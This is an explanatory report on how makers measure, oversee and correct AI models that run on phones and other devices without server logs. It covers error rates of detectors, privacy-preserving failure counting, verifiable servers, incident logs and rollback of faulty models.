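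If phones produce 2 billion summaries a day and 1 in 1,000 notifications is ambiguous in this way, a rate of 15 percent would still mean 300,000 invented associations a day. This estimate depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000, which is a guess. A sample of real notifications from volunteers would give a better figure.

A stronger objection may be that the auditors did not test exactly what writes the notifications. For its own summaries, Apple attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for that one task, and the developer interface may supply the model without it. AppleInsider considers the test close to what users of other companies' messaging apps would see, but it is less certain that the test matches Apple's own feature. Apple could resolve this by running the same texts through the feature and publishing the results.

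### Scam warnings during phone calls

Google's Scam Detection listens to a phone call and warns the user if the conversation resembles a scam. It uses Gemini Nano on Pixel 9 and later phones, and smaller machine-learning models on older Pixels. The feature is off by default. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who demands payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. The phone then makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning. The user can end the call or mark it as "Not a scam," according to nextpit.

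Google began a limited test of the feature in the United States in late 2024. It has since reached Pixel phones in 12 countries and the Samsung Galaxy S26 in the United States. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that the feature helps millions of users.

Google's descriptions of the feature include neither a false-alarm rate nor a missed-scam rate. Google's *Use Scam Detection* states only that the feature is "not 100% accurate" and cannot detect every scam call. The number of users doesn't measure accuracy, because a detector that caught nine scams in ten could have as many users as one that caught two in ten.

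The missing figures matter because most calls are probably legitimate. If 1 in 100 calls is a scam, and the detector catches 90 percent of scams but also flags 1 percent of legitimate calls, slightly more than half of its warnings are wrong. Some of these false warnings would interrupt calls from a bank or a hospital. A missed scam is worse, especially if the user takes the lack of a warning as a sign that the caller is honest.

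Privacy makes the rates of false alarms and missed scams hard to measure after release. Google (2024) promised that the phone does not store the call's audio or a transcript or send them anywhere, so nobody can retrieve them afterward. Users who tap "Not a scam" identify some false alarms, but a missed scam produces no warning to respond to. The victim may find out days later, when the audio and transcript are gone.

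Google could still measure the miss and false-alarm rates before release by playing recorded scam and honest calls to test phones. If 3,000 honest calls set off no warnings, Google could be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1 percent. Google warns that scammers change their scripts, so it would have to repeat the scam half of the test regularly.

### Three detectors with published numbers

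The three simpler detectors below, which run on phones and watches, have been in use for longer or have better figures. They are not language models, but they have the same problem of rare events and many users.

| Detector | Known error rate | Who bore the errors | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash detection on iPhones and Apple Watches | All 71 automatic calls from four ski areas in one weekend were false | Emergency dispatchers and ski patrols | Apple adjusted the software several times |
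| Apple Watch hypertension notifications | Misses 58.8% of people with the condition and flags 7.7% of people without it | Users, through false reassurance or needless worry | No known correction; Apple published the rates at launch |
| Android earthquake alerts | 3 false alerts among 1,279, but almost no urgent warnings before Turkey's 2023 earthquake | People near the epicenter | Google revised how the system estimates magnitude |

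#### Crash detection on ski slopes

Since 2022, new iPhones and Apple Watches have called emergency services if their sensors register what looks like a severe car crash and the owner does not respond to a countdown. A hard fall on skis can produce similar readings, and a skier may not notice the countdown if the device is under a thick jacket.

In December 2022, The Colorado Sun reported the 71 calls to the dispatch center in Summit County, Colorado. In Nagano, Japan, a fire department found that 134 of the 919 emergency calls it received in under six weeks were false, mostly from skiers' iPhones. Dispatchers could not ignore the false calls, because an injured skier who cannot speak would produce the same silent call. They had to phone back and, if nobody answered, send someone to look.

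These counts measure the burden on dispatchers, but not how often the detector fails per day of skiing, since nobody knows how many skiers carried one of the devices. They are also weak evidence about cars, where a much larger share of the calls may be real. Apple released software updates that winter and listed "optimizations" to crash detection in the release notes. It did not explain them or publish false-alarm rates before and after the updates, so outsiders could judge the changes only by whether the calls became rarer.

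#### Hypertension notifications

The Apple Watch feature, which American regulators cleared in September 2025, checks 30 days of data from the watch's optical heart sensor for signs of high blood pressure. In Apple's validation study of over 2,000 people, it had a sensitivity of 41.2 percent and a specificity of 92.3 percent.

Suppose 1,000 people use the watch, and 200 of them have high blood pressure without knowing it. The watch alerts 82 of the 200 and misses 118. It also alerts 62 of the 800 users without high blood pressure, so 57 percent of the alerts are right. That would be a poor result for a diagnosis, but an alert only leads the user to measure their blood pressure with a cuff for a week, which is cheap and safe.

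Missing more than half of all cases would be unacceptable in a detector for sudden emergencies, but high blood pressure usually does its damage over years, and a routine check can still find it. The main danger is that some of the 118 people missed will skip that check. Because Apple published the sensitivity, a doctor can tell patients that, in this example, getting no alert lowers the chance of high blood pressure only from 20 to about 14 percent.

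#### Earthquake alerts and the failure in Turkey

Android's earthquake system uses phones as sensors. When a phone that is lying still starts to shake, it sends a signal and its rough location to a Google server. The server decides whether an earthquake is happening by checking whether many phones in one area sent signals at once. If so, it estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and warns people farther away before the shaking reaches them.

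Google's team reported in *Science* in 2025 that, of the 1,279 events that had triggered alerts by March 2024, three were false. Thunderstorms caused two of these, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. Because there were so few false alerts, their true share is uncertain and could be as high as about 0.6 percent. A single false alert can still affect many people. In February 2025, the system sent phones in Brazil a warning of an earthquake that had not happened, and Google suspended the system there.

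The worst failure was a missed warning for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck southern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023. That earthquake and those that followed killed more than 55,000 people. The system detected the shaking but first estimated the magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so even 4.9 corresponds to less than 1/20,000 of the energy released.

The estimate determined which alert people received. A "Take Action" alert sounds a loud alarm even if the phone is on silent, while a "Be Aware" alert does not override that setting. Google sent the loud alert to only 469 people and the quiet one to about half a million, most of whom were probably asleep. When its researchers later changed the algorithm and replayed the event, they found that the system would have sent 67 million quiet alerts and 10 million loud ones, about 21,000 times as many loud alerts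 as people actually received.

In 2023, BBC reporters visited the affected cities, found no one who had received a warning, and raised doubts about the system. Google told them at the time that it had performed well. The figures became public two years later. Google could run the replay because the phones had sent their signals to a server, which still had the data. It could not do the same for a scam call that Gemini Nano missed.

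A replay is weaker evidence than a live success because engineers who know which earthquake the system missed can adjust the algorithm until it catches that one. The revised version also needs to work on large earthquakes that they did not use to adjust it, and those are rare.

### Language models in sensors, vehicles and health tools

There is very little to report about language models on devices other than phones and computers. Most small sensors have far too little memory to run one. A camera or home hub with a stronger chip could run one, but many such products send the difficult work to a server instead.

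Carmakers have put language models into voice assistants, but the best-known examples rely on a server. Volkswagen began adding ChatGPT to its assistant in 2024 through the supplier Cerence, which later announced a smaller model that runs in the car. There appears to be no public failure rate for such a model in everyday driving. The consequences of a mistake also depend on what the assistant controls and what the driver asks, since a wrong answer about a brake warning light could be dangerous, while a wrong restaurant is a nuisance.

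The case for running AI on the device is strongest for offline health tools, but the evidence on them comes mostly from prototypes and tests on exam questions. In the closest substantial field study, the AI ran on a server. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without one.

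Those results do not apply to a small offline model. The assistant in Nairobi used GPT-4o, a much larger model, and trained clinicians decided whether to follow its advice. The developers could also read its responses and improve the assistant during the rollout. A health worker with an offline phone would have a model that knows less about rare diseases, and perhaps no colleague to ask. No comparable study of such a tool appears to be public, so its benefits and dangers in practice are unknown.

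### Who found the faults

Outsiders who could see results from many devices at once usually exposed the documented failures. The BBC heard from readers about false headlines under its name. Dispatchers in Colorado received calls from skiers' phones across the county, and reporters in Turkey could ask people in several cities whether an alert had arrived. To some extent, these outsiders served as a substitute for a server log. Each phone owner saw at most one error and could not tell whether it was an isolated mistake.

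Outsiders could count failures, but only the makers knew how many summaries or days of skiing had no errors, so the public had memorable examples but no failure rates. The hypertension feature is the exception, because Apple measured its errors against a separate blood pressure reading and published the result before anyone relied on the feature.

The makers also published little evidence that their corrections worked. Apple added labels and adjusted its software, but did not publish error rates from before and after the changes. Google published a before-and-after comparison for the Turkish earthquake, using data that a fully on-device system would not have kept.

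Anyone who could spot a pattern of failures is much less likely to hear about mistakes in private messages, missed scam calls or bad medical advice given offline. Having few public complaints about such features is therefore weak evidence that they rarely fail.

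## Oversight without server logs

A company that keeps a server log can look for problems without waiting for complaints. It can search the log for misuse, such as one account trying many versions of a dangerous request. It can estimate how often the model fails by having people or a judge model check a random sample of answers. After an accident, it can look up what the user asked and how the model replied. After a correction, it can rerun the requests that used to fail.

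These four jobs need different information. Finding misuse means linking requests from the same person, and reconstructing an accident takes every detail of one event. Counting failures takes only a total, and a maker can check a fix by comparing totals from before and after. Several methods can therefore do part of a log's work while collecting much less private data:

| Method | What it records | Who can read it | Finds misuse | Counts failures | Reconstructs an accident | Checks a fix |
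|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | Requests and answers | The company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User reports | Failures that users notice and send in | The maker | Rarely | No | Sometimes | Weakly |
| Protected log on the device | Recent requests, answers and actions | The owner, or an investigator after an incident | No | No | Yes | No |
| Test jobs | Answers to the maker's own questions | The maker | No | On those questions | No | Yes |
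| Outside testing | Answers to a tester's questions | The tester | No | On those questions | Sometimes | If the old version still runs |
| Private counting | How many devices had a failure | The maker sees only the total | No | If the device recognizes the failure | No | With enough devices |
| Verifiable analysis server | A judge model's verdicts on real use | The maker sees only totals | No | Yes | No | Yes |

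### Reports from users

Users of Apple's Image Playground can rate a generated image with a thumbs up or down and add a comment, and app developers can report problems through a tool called Feedback Assistant, according to Apple. Such reports are good at revealing kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. They are poor at showing how common a failure is, because the number of reports depends on two other things:

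reports = failures × share that users notice × share of those that they report

Suppose a model writes 1 million false summaries a week, and users notice 10 percent of them and report 0.1 percent of those they notice. The maker gets 100 reports. If the model also invents 10,000 words a week, and users notice all of them and report 1 percent, the maker gets another 100. The two problems look equally common, although false summaries are 100 times as common as invented words. A drop in reports is also weak evidence that a fix worked, because users may have just stopped reporting errors.

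Automatic diagnostics don't depend on owners noticing failures, but most makers ask permission to collect the data, and the owners who agree may not be typical. Suppose 20 percent of owners agree, and the model fails on 1 percent of their requests but on 2 percent of everyone else's, perhaps because fewer of the others write in English. The diagnostics would show a failure rate of 1 percent when the true rate is 1.8 percent. Collecting more data from the same owners would not correct this.

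### A log that stays on the device

An aircraft's flight recorder stores detailed data that investigators normally read only after an accident. A phone or robot could keep a similar encrypted log that overwrites its oldest entries and can be opened only with the owner's permission or a court order. The log would need to include the model's version, the request, the answer, any action the model took and any decision by a guard model. The answer should be stored because rerunning the request on another machine may produce a different one.

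A phone can easily store a log of its model's requests. Twenty requests a day at 5 KB each come to about 3 MB a month. A robot produces far more data, since two cameras that each take 20 images a second, at 50 KB an image, fill 7.2 GB an hour. The robot could keep only the last ten minutes of images, which take 1.2 GB, and save them permanently when someone presses the emergency stop or the force limit is triggered. But if the robot hands someone the wrong medicine, the harm may not appear for hours. The robot should therefore keep a small text record of its tasks and movements for much longer than the images.

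An incident log also creates a privacy risk. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) points out that audit logs are themselves private data and need limits on what they contain, who can read them and how long they are kept. An abusive partner who shares a device might search the assistant's history, an employer might inspect a managed laptop, and a court might compel a journalist, doctor or lawyer to hand over a device.

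Deleting data from a device is hard because the system may have made other records from it. Microsoft's Recall saves snapshots of a computer's screen so that the user can search them later. It can also produce recognized text, a numerical index entry and a summary from each snapshot. Chung and Badhe therefore propose planting a known item, having the user delete it, and then checking every place where a copy could remain. An incident log and its backups would need the same check.

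Apple already lets users turn on a report of Apple Intelligence requests and export it as a file. According to an Apple privacy statement dated September 2026, the file lists requests the device sent to Private Cloud Compute or to outside extensions. This is useful for checking what left the phone, but it would not help someone investigate a false summary generated on the phone.

A log that only the owner can open does little to expose the owner's misuse. Investigators also can't use it to calculate a failure rate, because they see it only after something has gone wrong.

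### Sending test jobs to devices in use

A maker can also test the model on customers' devices without seeing what the customers do with it. Shekar and colleagues built this into Nexus, their system for choosing and running models on phones and computers:

1. The server, or a researcher, puts a job in a queue for a registered device. The job names a model and lists prompts, with expected answers if there are any.
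2. The phone asks the server for work at short intervals, then downloads the model and verifies the file.
3. The phone runs the prompts and checks whether each answer contains the expected text or pattern.
4. It sends back the answers, the pass or fail results, the speed and the battery temperature.
5. The server uses the results when it recommends models. It drops a version that failed to load on that device and ranks a version lower if it gave many wrong answers or ran hot.

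The answers contain nothing private, because the prompts come from the tester. The maker can have people read any answers that are too hard to grade with a simple text match. The method also works well for checking a fix, because the same phones can run the same prompts before and after an update.

A maker would want to cover every common combination of chip, operating system and inference engine. Running 3,000 prompts on each of 40 combinations takes 120,000 runs. If 1,000 phones with each combination share the work, each phone runs only three prompts, which takes about half a minute at ten seconds each. The job could wait until the phone is charging. The maker should also run some prompts on hot phones with other apps open.

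Test jobs carry a small risk of damaging the owner's phone. In an early experiment, Shekar and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on a Samsung phone with 8 GB of memory and left the phone unrecoverable. They have not reproduced the damage, but their Android app now refuses to load a model that needs more memory than the phone has free. All of their phone results come from one other phone, so Nexus shows that the mechanism works but not how it performs across a fleet.

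The main weakness of test jobs is that the maker chooses the questions. If nobody thinks to ask about a newly approved medicine, the phones will pass the test and still give users wrong doses.

### Testing by outsiders

An outsider can test an on-device model more thoroughly than a model on a server. The on-device model runs on the tester's own device, so its maker can't see the questions, limit their number or change the model during the test. AI Forensics tested Apple's model this way through the interface for app developers.

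Researchers can sometimes test models that have no such interface. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) examined the small task-specific models inside Apple's operating systems, which are much simpler than language models. The researchers ran ten phishing messages they had written through Apple's text message filters, and each filter labeled eight or nine of them "Transactional". With only ten messages, the filter that mislabeled eight could have a true error rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent on such messages, but even 44 percent would be poor. The test did not check whether the phone would have put the messages in the inbox.

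The AI Forensics audit had the same gap between the model and the finished feature. A maker could close it by letting testers run the exact feature on texts they choose. Testers also need the old version to check a fix, so they have to keep a device without the update.

### Counting failures without knowing who had them

Often a maker needs only a total. Survey researchers solved this problem in the 1960s for embarrassing questions, such as whether someone uses illegal drugs. In randomized response, each person gives a false answer with a known probability, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the researcher can correct the total. A phone can do the same:

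1. At the end of the week, the phone checks whether its model failed in a particular way, for example by writing a tool call that an app could not read.
2. It reports the truth with probability p and the opposite with probability q = 1 − p.
3. The maker counts the "yes" reports, I, from n phones.
4. The maker estimates how many phones really had the failure.

*Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025) gives the formula for the last step:

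estimated phones with a failure = (I − nq) / (p − q)

Here nq is the number of "yes" reports the maker would expect if no phone had failed. Dividing by p − q corrects for phones that failed but reported "no."

The privacy setting ε (epsilon) determines how often the phones report truthfully:

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 0, p is one half, so the reports reveal nothing. At ε = 1, p is 73.1 percent and q is 26.9 percent. If 0.1 percent of phones had the failure, a "yes" from one phone would raise the chance that it has the failure to only 0.27 percent. This kind of guarantee, called differential privacy, holds whatever else the maker knows about the phone's owner.

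#### How many phones it takes

Suppose 1 million phones report at ε = 1, and 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, had the failure:

| | Phones | Expected "yes" reports |
|---|---|---|
| Had the failure | 1,000 | 731 |
| Did not have it | 999,000 | 268,672 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 269,403 |

If no phone had failed, the maker would expect 268,941 "yes" reports. The failures add only 462, which is barely detectable because chance alone typically moves the total by about 443 in either direction.

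*Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) derives the variance of the estimated rate. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the mistake:

standard error = √(e^ε / n) / (e^ε − 1)

| Phones reporting | Standard error at ε = 1 | Usual range of estimates if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.096% | 0 to 0.29% |
| 10 million | 0.030% | 0.04 to 0.16% |
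| 100 million | 0.0096% | 0.08 to 0.12% |

Using a hundred times as many phones reduces the error in the estimated failure rate only tenfold. The maker could tell whether a fix had halved the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent with 100 million phones, but not with 1 million.

Failures in small groups are hard to detect even in a huge fleet. If 100,000 of the 100 million phones use Welsh, the standard error for Welsh is 0.3 percentage points, so a failure would have to affect well over half a percent of those phones before the maker could be confident it was real.

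Asking more questions makes the problem worse because the privacy losses add up. In the worst case, a phone that answers ten questions at ε = 1 each reveals as much as one answer at ε = 10, which is truthful more than 99.99 percent of the time. To keep the total at 1, the maker can allow each question an ε of 0.1, but the standard error with 1 million phones then rises to 1 percent. The same limit applies when the maker repeats one question every week.

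#### Failures that a phone can recognize

A device can count only the failures it can detect. A phone can detect a crash, an answer that took too long, or a tool call with a missing bracket. It can also count signs of a possible failure, such as a user deleting a suggested reply or marking a scam warning as wrong. These signs are ambiguous, since people delete good suggestions too.

A phone cannot count false summaries if its model cannot detect them. A more capable checker on the phone would help, but if the phone could run one, the maker could use it to prevent the failures as well as count them. Private counting therefore works best for crashes, format errors and rejected suggestions, and is nearly useless for invented medicine doses and missed scams.

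#### More accurate totals

Randomized response is inaccurate because every phone adds its own noise. If the maker could trust one person to collect the true answers and add noise only to the total, the noise at ε = 1 would typically be about 1.4 phones, compared with about 960 in the example with 1 million phones. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Apple, describes a way to get close to that accuracy without trusting anyone with the answers.

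One design splits each phone's answer between two servers. Suppose a phone had a failure, which counts as 1. It picks a random number, say 6,204, and sends it to one server, then sends −6,203 to the other. Neither number alone reveals whether the phone had a failure, but the two add up to 1. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums together give the total number of failures. This keeps each phone's answer private as long as the servers' operators do not combine the individual numbers.

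Talwar and colleagues' design also hides from the servers which phones took part, by combining random sampling with anonymous delivery. This matters for rare error codes. It would be efficient for only the phones with an error to report, but in an ordinary system, sending a report would then reveal that a phone had an error.

Google has a different method, described in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026). Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add the messages together while they are still encrypted. Small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, with noise added, but not any single message. Google's earlier systems required phones to stay online for several rounds of messages, which limited their use.

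### Servers whose software outsiders can verify

More accurate totals do not help a phone detect a false summary. A larger model on a server could check the summary, but the text would have to leave the phone. Google lets a server analyze the text while preventing Google's staff from reading it.

The system relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which program it is running. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, set out the steps:

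1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
2. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy and the software that manages the keys appear in a public record. Google cannot quietly show different phones different versions.
3. The key software, which itself runs in a protected environment, gives the decryption key only to the programs on the list.
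4. A language model inside the protected environment reads each upload separately and assigns it to a category.
5. The system adds up the categories, adds noise and releases only the totals.

The code is open source, so anyone can check that the published program matches the one on the server. Even a prompt written to single out one user would reveal nothing about that person, because the system adds the noise to the total after the model has finished.

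*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) proposes using a judge model in this system to rate the summaries written by phones. This would fill the largest gap in private counting. With 100,000 summaries, the noise that protects privacy would be negligible, but the maker would still have to correct for the judge's mistakes. That correction requires summaries labeled by people, and nobody is allowed to read the real ones. The maker could instead use summaries from paid volunteers, if those summaries resemble the ones from ordinary use.

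The guarantees have limits. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of encrypted data and a program's timing and pattern of memory use can leak information. Outsiders also cannot verify when the server deletes the uploads. In the June 2026 slides *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon notes known attacks on the current hardware. The formal guarantee covers a single upload, so it covers a person for a whole week only if their phone uploads just once that week.

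#### Private Cloud Compute

Apple makes its Private Cloud Compute servers verifiable to show that they don't keep the content of requests or responses. Apple may record the approximate size of a request and its response, the features it used and the time it took. These records could reveal slow requests, but they would not help anyone find misuse, count wrong answers or reconstruct what the model told a user. Handing a request from the device to these servers therefore improves the answer but still leaves no log of its content.

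Apple publishes specifications and measurements of the server software and provides an environment where researchers can inspect it. Chung and Badhe say such an environment yields evidence only when someone runs an experiment in it. An independent examination of Private Cloud Compute covers how Apple sets up the servers but not how the AI service behaves.

The system also became more complicated in 2026. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the new Siri uses Nvidia chips and a custom version of Google's Gemini. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) noted that outsiders largely had to take Apple's word that the new arrangement was secure until the company opened it to outside inspection. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Sullivan that consumers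 often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that Apple's openness "at least facilitates external validation of their claims."

### What Apple and Google measure now

Both companies already collect private totals, but mostly to learn what people use their models for. Apple explained in April 2025 how it does this for Genmoji, a feature that draws emoji from a description. It checks for a particular phrase on randomly chosen phones whose owners share Device Analytics, and the phones sometimes send a random reply instead of the true one. Apple adds enough randomness that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. This protects unusual requests, but it would also keep Apple from learning about a dangerous failure triggered by wording that only 50 people use.

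Email summaries need another approach, because no two people write the same email. Apple has a language model write a large set of invented emails and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its topic, language and length. It sends the embeddings to a small number of phones whose owners have agreed to take part. Each phone finds the embedding closest to a few of its own recent emails and sends Apple a noisy report of the match. Apple then tests and trains its models on the invented emails that were matched most often. Apple was doing this in test versions of its software by April 2025.

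This partly solves the main problem with test jobs, since the maker can choose questions that resemble what people write. It still does not measure how often the model fails on users' actual emails, and the rarest kinds of email are again the least likely to appear.

Google uses its verifiable servers for Recorder, the Pixel phone's app for recording and transcribing speech. Owners who turn on "Improve for everyone" share some transcripts, which a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model sorts into topics such as reminders and business meetings. Lagzdin and Ramage published a chart of the topics but no error rate for the summaries. According to Tandon, the system handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and runs only on ordinary processors. Rating transcripts in detail is future work that needs faster chips.

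Google's plans for SafetyCore come closer to measuring failures. SafetyCore is an Android service that supports on-device protections against unwanted content. Gascón and Raykova write that Google will use encrypted totals to measure how well its detectors work in practice. They list the real-world error rate among the things a maker cannot learn just from knowing that its model is running. They do not explain how a phone would count the threats its detector missed.

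### An audit based on public documents

Outsiders can at least check what the makers have committed to in writing. Chung and Badhe developed an audit method for doing so and applied it to four systems from Apple, Google and Microsoft. For each system, they specify the feature and version, then rate five kinds of control from 0 to 3. Level 0 requires evidence that a control is absent. Level 1 means a broad control or promise, level 2 a control designed for that feature, and level 3 a control that testing has shown to work. If the documents are inconclusive, they rate the control "undetermined" rather than 0.

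| System | Access to data | Limits on combining data | Memory and deletion | Tool use and routing | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, 2025 developer interface | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute, single requests | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Google's AICore with Gemini Nano | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
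| Microsoft's Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

No system reached level 3, as expected, since public documents rarely include test results. The column on tool use and routing is more useful. In all four cases, the documents don't show whether users get adequate notice when the system calls a tool or sends data elsewhere, though the companies may well give it. To settle this, the companies would have to publish what triggers the notice, who sees it and when, where the data goes, what kind of data it is, and a record from a real run. Apple's exportable report is not enough, because a user who reads it afterward may have had no warning before the data left.

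The audit rates controls over data, so a system could get high ratings and still write false summaries. Both authors work at Google, and a colleague there rated the same systems separately. The two sets of ratings agreed on 19 of 20 items, but 12 of those items were in columns where every system got the same rating, so this is weak evidence that other auditors would agree. The ratings differed only on accountability for Google's AICore, and the final table uses the less favorable one. That counts against an obvious bias toward Google, but someone outside the company should still repeat the audit.

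#### An event record without messages

Chung and Badhe also propose a record that devices could send to security staff without any messages, screenshots or inferred facts. Each entry would contain:

- the feature, region, policy version and type of task
- the version of the software
- the type of event, such as a tool call, a notice or a deletion check
- a code that stands for the recipient of any data
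- whether the device observed the event, failed to report it or did not collect it

If an update caused phones in one country to send data to a new recipient, an analyst comparing the old and new versions would see an unfamiliar recipient code. The analyst could then check whether each transfer has a matching notice and whether anyone reviewed the change, without needing to know what the messages contained. To protect people in small groups, the system would leave out any group below a set size and change the recipient codes regularly.

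The proposal does not treat a missing report as evidence that nothing went wrong, which matters because a crash can also destroy its own report. The record could help investigators trace where data went and check whether an update to the routing worked, but it could not show that an answer was wrong. Chung and Badhe collected no data from devices, so nobody knows how many real problems the record would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

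### Whether unlogged use is acceptable

Apple calls privacy "a fundamental human right", and many people would accept some loss of safety to protect it. A log of someone's requests may reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a plan to leave a violent partner. A company can promise not to read the log, but a thief, a government or the company's next owner may still read it. People who know about the log may also stop asking questions, which makes them less safe if the question was about a symptom.

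This argument applies to uses where the person who chose the feature bears most of the harm from a mistake and can usually see it, such as drafting messages, translating text, summarizing personal notes and asking sensitive questions. The maker still needs to know how well the model works, but it can learn a good deal from test jobs and private counting without keeping a record of anyone's requests.

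Others argue that some products should not ship unless they keep records, whether or not the law requires them. A worker injured by a robot did not choose it and needs evidence of what happened. Records can also protect people near other robots of the same model. If 100,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year and injure someone once per million hours, there are 200 injuries a year. If records from the first few let the maker fix a cause behind half of them, the fix prevents about 100 injuries a year. This argument applies to vehicles, robots that work near people, and agents that make payments. A protected log on the machine is enough for most of these uses, so the maker does not need a continuous copy.

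Offline medical advice is harder to oversee because the information is very private and bad advice can do serious harm. An encrypted log that the patient controls seems the best compromise. It should be on by default, so that there is a record if something goes wrong, but easy to delete. The case for a mandatory record is much stronger when a health worker uses the tool to treat other people, since clinics already keep records of treatment.

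Logging a call to check scam detection would record a caller who never agreed to it. The phone could instead keep only the detector's score and ask the owner a few days later whether the call was a scam. News summaries also involve people who never agreed, but the maker can check them without user data by running published headlines through its own phones every day and having people read the results.

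The two sides disagree most about deliberate misuse, because a log on the device does not help when the offender owns the device. Only a central record could reveal a pattern of attempts, but with the guard model in the earlier example, staff would have to read about 2 million harmless private requests a day to find 18,000 dangerous ones. A determined offender could also avoid the central record by downloading an open model such as Gemma 4 and running it offline.

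For most requests, universal logging is therefore not worth its drawbacks. It is also the wrong way to prevent the gravest harms, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands, because a log might reveal the request only after the model had answered. The maker has to address those harms before release.

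## Correcting a released model and legal responsibility for its failures

Testing before release will not catch every failure, so a maker also needs ways to correct a model that is already on people's devices. The quickest way is usually to switch off the feature that uses the model. A phone can regularly check a settings file on the maker's server and hide any feature the file marks as disabled. The file is small, so even an old phone with little free storage can download it, provided its software was built to check for it.

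A device that stays offline never receives the instruction to turn a feature off. The maker could have the feature turn itself off after 30 days without contact, but that would disable an offline first-aid tool where people need it most. Apple suspended news summaries through an operating-system update, so phones without the update could presumably keep producing them.

Replacing the model requires a much larger download. Apple ties its model to the operating system, and its *Foundation Models updates* lists new versions with iOS 26.4 and iOS 27. On Android, AICore downloads new versions of Gemini Nano in the background. Apps that include their own model can update it through Google's app store. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* explains that the phone fetches only the parts that changed, and that a download over 200 MB waits for Wi-Fi unless the user agrees to use mobile data.

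A maker can also replace an adapter, the small set of extra weights for one task, without changing the model itself. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* gives an adapter's size as about 160 MB, roughly a fifth of what a 3-billion-parameter model needs at 2 bits. But each adapter works only with the model version it was trained for, and outside developers can no longer use adapters on new iPhones. A reply in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, confirms that support ended with the 2026 operating systems.

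### Staged release and rollback

Makers often send an update to a few devices first. Apple's *App Store Connect Help* describes a phased app update that reaches 1 percent of users with automatic updates on the first day, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent on the following days, and all of them on the seventh. The developer can pause the rollout for up to 30 days.

This works well for crashes. If an app has 10 million such users and the new version crashes on 1 phone in 1,000, about 100 crashes will occur on the first day. It works poorly for wrong answers, which phones cannot detect. A week is also short compared with the eight weeks between the first publicized false headline and Apple's suspension of news summaries.

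According to Google, when a developer halts a faulty release on Google Play, whether staged or full, users who already have that version stay on it until the developer releases another update. Halting a full release brings back the previous version, but Google offers it only to new users and people who do not have the halted one.

According to Google's *About Android AICore*, a phone keeps the old Gemini Nano model for up to three days after an update and can return to it instantly if the new one encounters an error. A model that invents medicine doses may never trigger such an error, and the old copy will probably be gone by the time someone notices the problem. Rolling back also restores any fault that the update fixed.

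| Correction | Needs a connection? | On an old device | On an offline device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote switch-off | Yes, for a tiny file | Works if the software checks for it | Feature stays on unless it expires |
| New model | Yes, often Wi-Fi | Fails if the device cannot run it | Old model stays |
| New adapter | Yes, for a smaller download | Fails if the model version does not match | Old adapter stays |
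| Pausing a staged release | Yes | Protects only devices not yet updated | No effect |
| Rollback to a stored copy | No | Needs room for two models | Works until the phone deletes the copy |

A technician can update an offline robot by hand, but this takes a visit to every machine.

### Failures during a slow update

Devices keep failing until the fix reaches them. If it reaches half of the remaining devices each month, the share still waiting after t months is (1/2)ᵗ. Adding this up over all future months gives:

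failures still to come = original failures per month × 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × original failures per month

The summary model in the earlier example misled 200,000 people a day, so it would mislead about 8.7 million more during such an update. A remote switch-off that reached 90 percent of the remaining phones each day would reduce that number to about 87,000.

The formula assumes that every device eventually gets the fix. In June 2026, 7 percent of iPhones ran a version older than iOS 18, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 86% on Recent iPhones, 79% Overall [Chart]* (2026). Suppose the same share of phones with a faulty model never gets the fix and stays in use for three more years. Those phones add 2.5 months' worth of failures (0.07 × 36) and the other 93 percent add 1.3, so phones that never update account for almost two thirds of the remaining failures.

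Official figures show how much adoption speed varies. Apple released iOS 26 on September 15, 2025, and 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) report its adoption on two later dates. Android 16 was released on June 10, 2025, according to heise online's *New numbers on version distribution*, and its 7.5% share of devices is reported in 9to5Google's *Android 16 is on 7.5% of devices in latest distribution numbers update*.

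| Version and date | Days since release | Phones from the last four years | All devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26, February 12, 2026 | 150 | 74% | 66% |
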